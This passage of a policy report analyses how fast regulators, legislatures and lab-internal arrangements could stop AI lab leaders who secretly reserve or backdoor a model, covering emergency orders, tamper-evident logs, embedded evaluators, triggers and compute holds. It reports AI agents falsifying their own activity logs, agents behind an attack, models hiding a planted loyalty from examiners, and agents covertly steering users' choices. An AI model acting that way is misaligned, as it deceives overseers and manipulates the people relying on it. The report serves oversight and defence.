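The order could have made such a scheme easier. Until June 26 it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using either model. Many researchers at AI companies are foreign, and some might have noticed odd behaviour in the model or asked who was using so much computing capacity. If leaders were already reserving a model for themselves, an order like this would give them an acceptable-sounding reason to deny access to much of the staff.

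A rule that the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026 has the same limitation. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the rule restricts remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, closing a loophole that let Chinese companies use American chips through data centres in other countries. It wouldn't affect an American executive using an American company's computers in the United States.

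Export controls would be much more useful against leaders who planned to send a model's weights abroad. That would be a transfer of technology, so most of the arguments about remote access would no longer matter. The department could, within a day, order the company not to send the weights anywhere. The military intelligence rule might not apply to a transfer to a friendly firm in Switzerland, although Lutnick's letter covered every country. The order would have to arrive before the copying finished, because an American court would struggle to get the weights back.

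### A bank, an aircraft and a chatbot

Other authorities have moved almost as fast as the Commerce Department, usually on firmer legal ground.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced on the evening of Wednesday, March 8, 2023, that it had lost $1.8 billion selling investments and needed to raise money. On Thursday its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by Friday they had asked to withdraw roughly $100 billion more. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement, and put the FDIC in charge. By Monday the FDIC had a new chief executive running a replacement bank.

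The regulator could close the bank without first proving wrongdoing. State law allowed it to take over a bank that was insolvent or couldn't pay its depositors, and the bank's own accounts showed it had run out of cash. But government supervisors had been much slower to deal with the causes. A Federal Reserve review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

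The aviation case was faster still. On the evening of Friday, January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 that had just left Portland, Oregon. The next day, before it knew the cause, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft with the same type of panel. The FAA can issue an emergency order when a dangerous fault in one aircraft is likely to exist in others of the same design. Investigators reported a month later that four bolts had probably been missing. By then the FAA had approved an inspection procedure and most of the aircraft were flying again.

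The FAA took longer to act when the facts were less obvious. A Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, more than four months after the first. The faulty flight software was not visible from outside, unlike the hole in the wall that passengers saw in Portland.

Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data two days after first formally questioning them. On January 28, 2025, it asked them what personal data they collected and where they kept it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On January 30 the authority found this answer completely insufficient, issued the order with immediate effect and opened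 an investigation. European privacy law lets national authorities impose temporary limits of this kind.

The Italian authority didn't need to prove what DeepSeek had done with anyone's data, because the refusal to answer was sufficient grounds for the order. Under a similar rule for AI laboratories, a company that wouldn't say who was using its newest model could lose permission to run it until it answered. This would remove much of the delay in verification. However, the Italian order could restrain only the companies. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so people in Italy could keep running it on their own computers.

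### What made these actions fast

| Action | Time to the order | Existing authority | What officials could see | Defined trigger | Already informed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | About a day after Amazon's warning | Disputed | A public model and a report of a jailbreak | A broad "unacceptable risk" | Yes, from testing before launch |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Under two days after its announcement | Clear | Withdrawals and a cash shortfall | Insolvency or inability to pay | Yes, from routine supervision |
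| Boeing 737 MAX 9 | The next day | Clear | A hole in an aircraft | A fault likely in others of the design | Yes, from certifying the design |
| DeepSeek | Two days after the first questions | Clear, though DeepSeek disputed it | A public service and the companies' reply | Suspected breach of privacy law | Only slightly |

These are some of the fastest examples, so they show how quickly government can act when conditions are good, not its usual speed.

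In all four cases, officials already had the power they needed when the emergency began. Nobody had to draft a law or decide which agency was responsible. Clear authority also makes a company less likely to defy an order, and gives its staff and suppliers a simple reason to refuse if a chief executive tells them to ignore it.

A defined trigger saves time because officials can argue about whether something happened instead of how serious it needs to be. The Commerce Department issued its order without a precise trigger, but the argument it had avoided beforehand then took up much of the next 18 days. It is easier to test whether a bank can pay its customers than whether a chief executive has too much private access to a model, so a usable law would need something closer to a rule that more than one independent person must approve such access.

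Previous contact helped officials understand the warning. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and officials had been following Mythos for months. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. So although Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy's call, it followed weeks of preparation, and an office that had never dealt with the laboratory would have taken longer.

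Whether the facts are visible seems to matter most, since officials in all four cases could examine something outside the company's control. When the facts are hidden, even the Commerce Department is slow. It began looking into Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls. According to its own account, reported by NPR, officials inspected the company in person and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation that began in 2025. That investigation was still under way in November 2026. The department could probably have sent Megaspeed's supplier a letter in an afternoon, but it first had to find out where the chips were going.

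If a laboratory's leaders misused an unreleased model, the case would resemble Megaspeed much more than a bank run. Officials would not see customers losing money or a hole in an aircraft. An insider could partly make up for this lack of visible evidence by supplying and explaining access logs, but officials would still need a way to check that the logs were real.

### The danger of acting first

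Officials who can give orders before a hearing can act on bad evidence or for bad reasons, and the June order against Anthropic may have been an example of both. The President had already told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the new restrictions by saying that every day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Sacks denied that the June order had anything to do with that dispute, according to Fortune (2026). An official told Axios that the government wasn't restricting other companies' models because they weren't as capable as Mythos. That could be true, but Lutnick hadn't published a standard that would let anyone check.

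In return for the lifting of the order, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for restoring them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official under George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop).

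A greater worry is that the people seeking control could use the power themselves. Suppose a chief executive tells a friendly cabinet secretary that foreign spies are after his company's best model. The secretary orders the company to restrict the model to a short list of trusted Americans, and the chief executive writes the list. He then has exclusive access with the government's approval, and he can tell an engineer who complains that she is objecting to a national security measure. He could also report jailbreaks of a rival's models in the hope that the government will order them withdrawn. Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups also covers heads of state, who might use emergency powers to take over a laboratory rather than protect it from its leaders.

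Making an emergency order short and reviewable can limit the harm if the order is mistaken. A bank officer suspended by a federal banking agency can ask a judge within ten days to lift the suspension. An order against a laboratory could expire after two weeks unless a judge renewed it, and could cover only preserving records and freezing a few people's access to one model. Such an order, if mistaken, would harm an innocent executive far less than the June order harmed Anthropic, which lost its flagship product for 18 days.

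A simple calculation shows why officials might reasonably act on weak evidence, and why that is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true. Suppose successful entrenchment would do 100 times as much harm as freezing an innocent executive's access, and a freeze would prevent it half the time. The freeze is worthwhile if:

0.5 × 100 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

That is true whenever *p* is above about 2%. But if officials acted every time the probability was just over 2%, about 49 in 50 of their orders would hit innocent people. A hostile government could find grounds for a 2% suspicion about almost any company it disliked. The calculation also depends on the officials being honest, and the objection is that they may not be.

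Requiring an independent trigger for these orders would help more than a promise to be careful. In *Mallen*, the FDIC could suspend a bank official only after someone else had brought criminal charges. Waiting for an indictment would take far too long in most entrenchment cases, but the law could instead require a sworn statement from an insider and the agreement of a second official who doesn't answer to the official issuing the order.

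Court review also helps only if it is quick. Anthropic negotiated with the government over the June order, and the customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, did not file until June 23. If someone had sued on the day of the letter and the court had moved as fast as Judge Lin did in March, it would have ruled on June 29, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. At that speed, a court can end a mistaken order of a few weeks only slightly early. Automatic expiry would protect an innocent company better, though officials could reissue the order.

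### The three hypothetical cases

In the access case, no federal department clearly has the power to take an unreleased model away from an American chief executive. Officials could still call the company and demand that it freeze his access, as they did with Anthropic before sending the letter. Directors who wanted government contracts might agree. If the chief executive controlled the company, he could ignore the demand and use the warning to speed up.

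A department with the right power could shorten the response considerably when an insider has good evidence. In the earlier example of such a case, the response took nine days, including four for the decision, order and compliance. If a department completed those three steps in one day, as Commerce did, the total would fall to six days. In the example where nobody noticed the scheme at first, the same change would reduce the total only from 31 days to 28.

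The engineer would also find it harder to reach anyone important. Jassy could speak to the Treasury Secretary within hours because he ran Amazon. A letter from an unknown engineer might sit in a general inbox for days, as OpenAI's message to Australia did. She might get through faster by telling a large investor or the company that supplies the laboratory's computers. But California's whistleblower protections don't list investors as recipients, and an investor might care more about its shares than about her job.

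An emergency order could do more in the loyalty case if the company was already selling the model. The June order took Fable away from the public in under five hours, and the government could also stop its own agencies from using a suspect model. Either step would slow the spread of the loyalty while experts examined the training data. However, a hidden loyalty could be harder to demonstrate to officials than a jailbreak, because a model trained to hide it might behave perfectly in front of them. Companies abroad would lose access first, and the leaders could keep using the model inside the United States to build its successor.

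Banks and AI laboratories differ most when someone tries to take control of them. Someone who wants to take control of an American bank normally has to give its federal regulator 60 days' notice, and the regulator can refuse. Nobody needs the Commerce Department's permission to change the directors of a private AI company, and the department couldn't reinstate the old ones. If the new directors tried to send the model's weights abroad, the department could forbid the transfer within a day, which might keep the takeover reversible until a Delaware judge decided who was in charge.

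## Legislatures

South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law less than three hours after the president declared it on the night of December 3, 2024, using a power the constitution already gave it. California's legislature, which was writing a new law, took eight months to pass SB 53. Legislators can also pressure people through hearings and demands for documents, which is mostly how Congress and the Australian parliament responded to the AI incidents of 2026.

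### How long a new law takes

A bill in Congress must pass both chambers in the same words and then be signed by the president. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The process is rarely predictable and varies widely between bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Fewer than one bill in 20 becomes law, and any that hasn't passed when a two-year Congress ends must start again.

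California's timetable is more regular. Legislators introduce most bills in January or February and take their last votes in August or September. The governor then has about a month to sign or veto, and ordinary laws take effect the following January 1. A successful bill typically takes seven to nine months from introduction to signature, and close to a year to take effect.

| Step | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
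|---|---|---|
| Introduction | January 7, 2025 | March 5, 2025 |
| Final passage | September 13, 2025 | June 12, 2025 |
| Signature | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 |
| Entry into force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Introduction to signature | Almost 9 months | Over 9 months |
| Introduction to entry into force | Almost 12 months | Almost 22 months |

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Counting from SB 1047, California took almost 23 months to put a frontier AI law into force. New York's legislature acted quickly, but Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill for six months while she negotiated changes to it.

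Neither state treated its bill as an emergency, though both have faster procedures. A California bill normally waits 30 days before a committee can hear it, but three-quarters of a chamber can waive the wait. An urgency law passed by two-thirds of each chamber takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. New York's governor can waive the usual three-day wait before a vote. In January 2013 the state introduced, passed and signed a major gun-control law within about a day, but this followed weeks of negotiation after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in neighbouring Connecticut a month earlier.

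### The financial rescue of 2008

Congress can also act quickly. On September 20, 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on banks' bad mortgage assets. The House rejected a longer version on September 29, by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by about 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1, and the House passed it on October 3. President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon, 13 days after the Treasury sent its proposal.

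The Treasury had a head start because its staff had sketched a bank rescue plan that April. Falling share prices also made the emergency obvious to everyone, and the bill's defeat in the House made it worse, which helped to change members' minds. Even so, the first banks didn't receive money until October 28, 25 days after the president signed the bill.

If Congress worked at that speed on the warning from an insider whose evidence takes two days to check, 13 days of lawmaking would replace the three days for decision and order, and the total would rise from nine days to 19. On SB 53's timetable, from introduction to entry into force, the total would be a year.

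Legislatures that act quickly risk passing harmful provisions. The Treasury's original proposal said that no court or agency could review the Secretary's decisions. Congress removed that immunity, but it had less than two weeks to study the bill. Laboratory leaders who wanted to entrench themselves might welcome a similar rush after an AI disaster, especially if their company offered to help draft the law. A clause letting only "trusted" executives use the strongest models could look like a safety measure.

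The US Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees. But in 1977 it upheld a law that put Richard Nixon's White House tapes in government custody, partly because the law's purpose wasn't to punish him. After resigning as president in 1974, Nixon had made an agreement with the government that would have let him eventually destroy the tapes, and Congress passed the law about three months later. By the Court's reasoning, Congress could probably order a laboratory to keep its access logs, but a law removing one named chief executive would be much harder to defend.

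### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police blocked parliament's gates, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Soldiers broke in through windows while staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it.

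The Assembly could act this quickly because Yoon had to announce martial law for people to obey it, so nobody needed to detect, report or verify anything. A chief executive who reserves a model for himself doesn't need to tell the public. Of the three hypothetical cases, only the control case is likely to produce an announcement, and then mainly at a listed company that has to report changes to its board or bylaws.

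The Assembly also had a clear power under Article 77 of the constitution, which requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it. The members didn't have to draft a law, prove that Yoon had bad motives or persuade a judge. Congress and the Australian parliament have no comparable power to cancel a company's decision by a vote, even if their members fully believe the engineer.

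Members of Congress would find it easier to meet than South Korean legislators did after their president declared martial law in December 2024, because a laboratory's leaders can't send troops to the Capitol. But Congress is often in recess in August and before elections, and the majority's leaders largely control what comes to a vote, so a minority can't call a vote on its own as soon as it receives a warning.

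Finally, the soldiers didn't enforce the blockade. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have members dragged out of the chamber, and he didn't carry out the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police. This condition may still hold at a laboratory while its leaders need engineers and administrators, who can also stall or refuse. It would no longer hold if obedient AI agents did the staff's work, which is the danger Forethought describes.

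Two conditions saved the most time in Seoul: the action was public, and legislators had the power to cancel it. A secret scheme by a laboratory's leaders would meet neither condition, and legislators would still lack the power to cancel it if it became public.

### Letters and hearings in Congress

House members asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the Hugging Face attack by August 24. The company handed over some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained to Sam Altman that the outside investigators had been hand-picked and had only six days of supervised access.

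Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions on September 9 and gave him until October 1 to answer. Hawley also accused OpenAI of redacting important details, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

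Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30, 71 days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents do too much work too quickly for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

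A letter from a legislator has no legal force. A committee can follow it with a subpoena, but if the recipient refuses to comply, the full chamber has to vote to hold the recipient in contempt, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, received a subpoena in September 2021 from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. The House voted to hold him in contempt four weeks later, and prosecutors charged him three weeks after that. That was quick, but he did not go to prison until July 2024, almost three years after the subpoena. A chief executive could finish most forms of entrenchment in that time.

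The threat of a subpoena can bring people to a hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify before the New York City Council on October 5 only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin. SpaceX's AI business did not attend, even though the city had issued a subpoena (Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026)). The executives who came were under oath, but they were policy and safety staff, and Menin was frustrated by how few direct answers they gave.

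Congressional investigators may face more delay. On November 20, President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress and to withhold communications that it considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Any laboratory that sells to the government would have to comply. A chief executive on good terms with the White House could use the consultation as an excuse to delay, and White House officials would learn what Congress was asking.

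The timing of a warning also matters. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections but don't take control until January 2027. If an engineer brought evidence to a Democratic committee member in December 2026, that member could write letters but couldn't issue a subpoena alone.

### Binding federal law by December 2026

By early December, Congress had not enacted a binding law on frontier AI safety in response to the incidents. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was still revising one of the more promising bills, the FRONTIER Act, to add broader incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

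House Democrats asked five AI companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the request was non-binding. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that many AI proposals will fail before the 2028 elections because of vetoes, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats. It adds that a major AI incident could change this, as could pressure on Republicans from voters, 66% of whom wanted more AI regulation in an October survey.

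Restrictions on chip exports had better prospects because members of Congress could attach them to the annual defence bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggested that Congress might act before the new members arrived. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips was already binding, but both the rule and the proposed restrictions were aimed at China, not at a laboratory's own leaders.

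The White House meanwhile relied on its voluntary accord. On December 3 it said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and would "aim" to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

### Australia's parliamentary inquiry

Australia's parliament moved faster than Congress in questioning OpenAI about the Medicare breach. It had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the breach, so members could question OpenAI on October 6, which was 25 days after officials first saw the company's email. Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has little practical way to compel someone in California.

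At the hearing, Jason Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He also said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Six days later the committee wrote to the Prime Minister with early advice, including a proposal to place independent experts inside leading AI companies (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). On November 10, 60 days after officials saw the email, the government promised to legislate. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. But the announcement included no draft bill or starting date (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).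 The committee then published its final report with 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)).

### What a legislator could do with a warning

A member of Congress can make evidence public within hours. In June 1971, court orders were stopping two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Gravel read from them at a late-night subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into the record. The Supreme Court later confirmed that the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over such acts, but the person who leaked the documents doesn't get the same protection.

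Publicizing an engineer's warning could bring it to directors, shareholders and the Attorney General on the same day, and encourage other employees to come forward. But it would also alert the leaders, so a legislator who received access logs should have someone freeze the leaders' access before reading the logs aloud. If the independent directors are willing to act, calling them privately that evening could achieve more than holding a hearing two months later.

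New legislation is most likely to work in the loyalty case, where there may be months to act. Congress could require the company to preserve its training data and older versions of the model. But even if Congress moved as fast as it did in 2008, the leaders would have about two weeks to destroy this evidence before the law passed, so a court would have to order its preservation first.

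## Arrangements made in advance that would shorten the response

If nobody has prepared for a warning, whoever receives it must first find records, experts and someone who can switch off the leaders' access. A company could arrange all of these in advance. The table uses the slowest version of the earlier hypothetical, in which an engineer takes ten days to notice that her chief executive has reserved a model for himself. The shorter times are guesses.

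| Stage of the response | Days unprepared | Arrangement made in advance | Days prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | Records of model use that outsiders read daily | 1 |
| Reporting | 3 | An outside evaluator in the building, whom staff can talk to privately | 1 |
| Verification | 14 | The same evaluator, with access to the logs | 2 |
| Decision, order and compliance | 4 | Triggers fixed beforehand, a named person who can order a stop, and suppliers bound to obey it | 1 |
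| Total | 31 | | 5 |

Detection and verification account for 21 of the 26 days saved.

### Records that leaders cannot alter

A company's computers can record who runs each model, how many copies they start, for which project and with whose approval. But the people who keep these logs work for the leaders. As a safeguard, each new entry can include a short code, called a hash, calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every code after it. If an outside body receives the latest code every hour, it can later check that nobody has rewritten the log. Google's Chrome browser has relied on a similar system since 2018, when it began requiring firms that vouch for websites' identities to list their certificates in public logs.

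The codes are safe to share because they reveal nothing about the company's research, but outsiders can't use them to tell what the chief executive is doing. Someone outside the company therefore has to read at least part of the log itself. Job titles, model names and numbers of copies would be enough to show that the newest model had gone from 300 users to four, so that person wouldn't need to see anyone's conversations with a model.

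Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power and secure their systems even against senior executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a register of AI agents, in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what the agents did, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July. If a chief executive were running 3,000 agents with no stated purpose, an outsider reading the register could ask about them the next morning.

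Information about who can use a laboratory's best model would also be useful to spies. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publishing who holds power shows others whom to pressure, so they would publish that each decision was made and its outcome, but leave the evidence with a supervisor. Letting a few vetted people read the information would still be a risk, though a smaller one than that posed by the hundreds of employees who may already know it.

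Companies could measure how well these arrangements work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work to see whether anyone catches them, much as the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport X-ray screens. An evaluator could similarly register a fictitious private project and time how long someone takes to ask about it. That would measure the detection lag, for which nobody currently has a real figure.

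### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with an employee's access. Anthropic acted first, and by mid-October six people from METR had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

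UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on risk. An engineer with a concern could therefore show her evidence to someone who doesn't work for the chief executive and may be able to check it the same day. METR has asked all developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would make such conversations safer.

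METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that the analysis didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers. They will see some unreleased models and training data, which an investigator would also need in the loyalty case. However, an evaluator looking for a model that works against the company might not check whether it favours one of the company's executives.

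Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Stopping a scheme within days depends less on what evaluators can publish than on whether they can call an independent director or a judge the evening they discover it. The published terms give neither company's evaluators the power to stop anything.

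Evaluators may also become too close to the companies they check. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund that every laboratory contributes to, so that no company could cut off a critic's income. An independent body would have to run the fund, and nobody has founded one yet.

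The teams are small, but six people could check an engineer's claim about how one executive used one model. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he is probably right about a general audit.

### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

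Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too friendly with the staff. The plant's owner must give them immediate access, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. A similar ban on warnings at a laboratory would let an inspector check the logs without alerting the leaders, who might otherwise speed up any misconduct.

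Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the comparison with banking makes Anthropic's plan look stronger than it is. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can also move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or demand more capital, which an evaluator with a desk and the right to publish can't do.

Even a supervisor with real powers may not use them in time. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

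Laboratories could give inspectors more power without waiting for a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI laboratories start similarly, with a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions. They concede that a laboratory facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract, so lasting supervision would need a statute.

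### Triggers and a person who can stop

American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. They adopted these rules after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020 the 7% rule halted trading four times, and no official had to decide during the panic whether prices had fallen far enough to justify a halt.

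A laboratory's triggers should also be facts that someone can check quickly. For example, a hold could begin when:

- fewer than 20 people can use the company's strongest model, and no independent director has approved the restriction;
- someone copies a model's weights without two approvals;
- a project uses more than a set amount of computing power without a named owner;
- the company fails to tell an evaluator within 24 hours who is using a model.

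None of these would prove misconduct. A security team might have a good reason to restrict a new model, and if a director approved the restriction beforehand, the trigger would not apply.

Someone still has to order the stop, and in *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues want that power held by one named person who doesn't report to the chief executive and whom the laboratory can't dismiss. They define control as the effective ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit it in time, and they add that these people must answer for failing to act. They would judge a company's claims about control by whether it could give a name, a date, a number and a stop that someone had used or tested.

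The proposal is mainly about dangerous models, so it would need changes to deal with entrenchment. The named person could stop a very large training run, the release of a powerful model, or agents operating outside a secure test environment. A chief executive who used an existing model privately inside the company would do none of these things, so the named person should also be able to stop the laboratory from restricting a model to a few people. Concerns would go first to a senior person at the laboratory, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. If the complaint is about the chief executive, the evaluator should be able to start with the independent directors or go directly to the outside body.

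Whoever decides should also avoid taking advice from the model in question. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

Congress could instead give officials the power to order a stop. Two bills introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security respectively. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. That power would not clearly cover an executive's misuse of a well-behaved model.

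### Time to build and time to check

A secret loyalty becomes harder to undo with every model that a suspect model helps to build. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish two figures for each new generation: how long it takes to build, from the start of training until it is ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that the team defined beforehand.

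Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every six weeks, and its only review team needs ten weeks for each. The team can't start a review until it finishes the previous one, so the delay between a model being ready and its review ending grows by four weeks each time. The sixth review ends 30 weeks after that model is ready, by which time the laboratory has built five newer models. If the sixth model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, all five might have inherited that loyalty.

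Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before it takes the next step. They don't claim that checking must always be faster than building, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the figures, so an outside supervisor should eventually record how long both building and checking take.

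Anthropic has adopted a simple version of this idea. For 14 days, it bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. In the loyalty case, that wait could give an engineer time to come forward before the loyalty spread to another generation of models. The wait would not help in the access case, because the chief executive could use the model for his own ends from the first day.

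### Suppliers of computing power

Even a willing company can take hours to stop its agents. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. If the chief executive had started the run, the staff might have hesitated much longer.

Laboratories rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which can act without a laboratory leader's cooperation. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that these suppliers make supervision a condition of service. A contract could require the supplier to suspend a listed account when it receives a valid hold and to confirm the suspension within an hour. It should also protect the supplier from being sued for obeying a hold that later proves mistaken, since its lawyers might otherwise advise it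 to wait.

The supplier must be able to tell one account from another. If it could only cut off the whole laboratory, a hold on one executive's account would also cut off thousands of researchers and perhaps hospitals that use the company's models. The evaluator and the supplier should practise holds on a test account, and occasionally on the chief executive's own.

This arrangement works best for Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend heavily on other companies' data centres. Google, Meta and SpaceX own many of theirs, so a separate team inside the company would have to carry out the hold, which is weaker protection. Suppliers can also have conflicts of interest. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so it should be able to carry out a hold but not start one.

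### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 could put some of these arrangements in place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

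| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to have the board committee meet |

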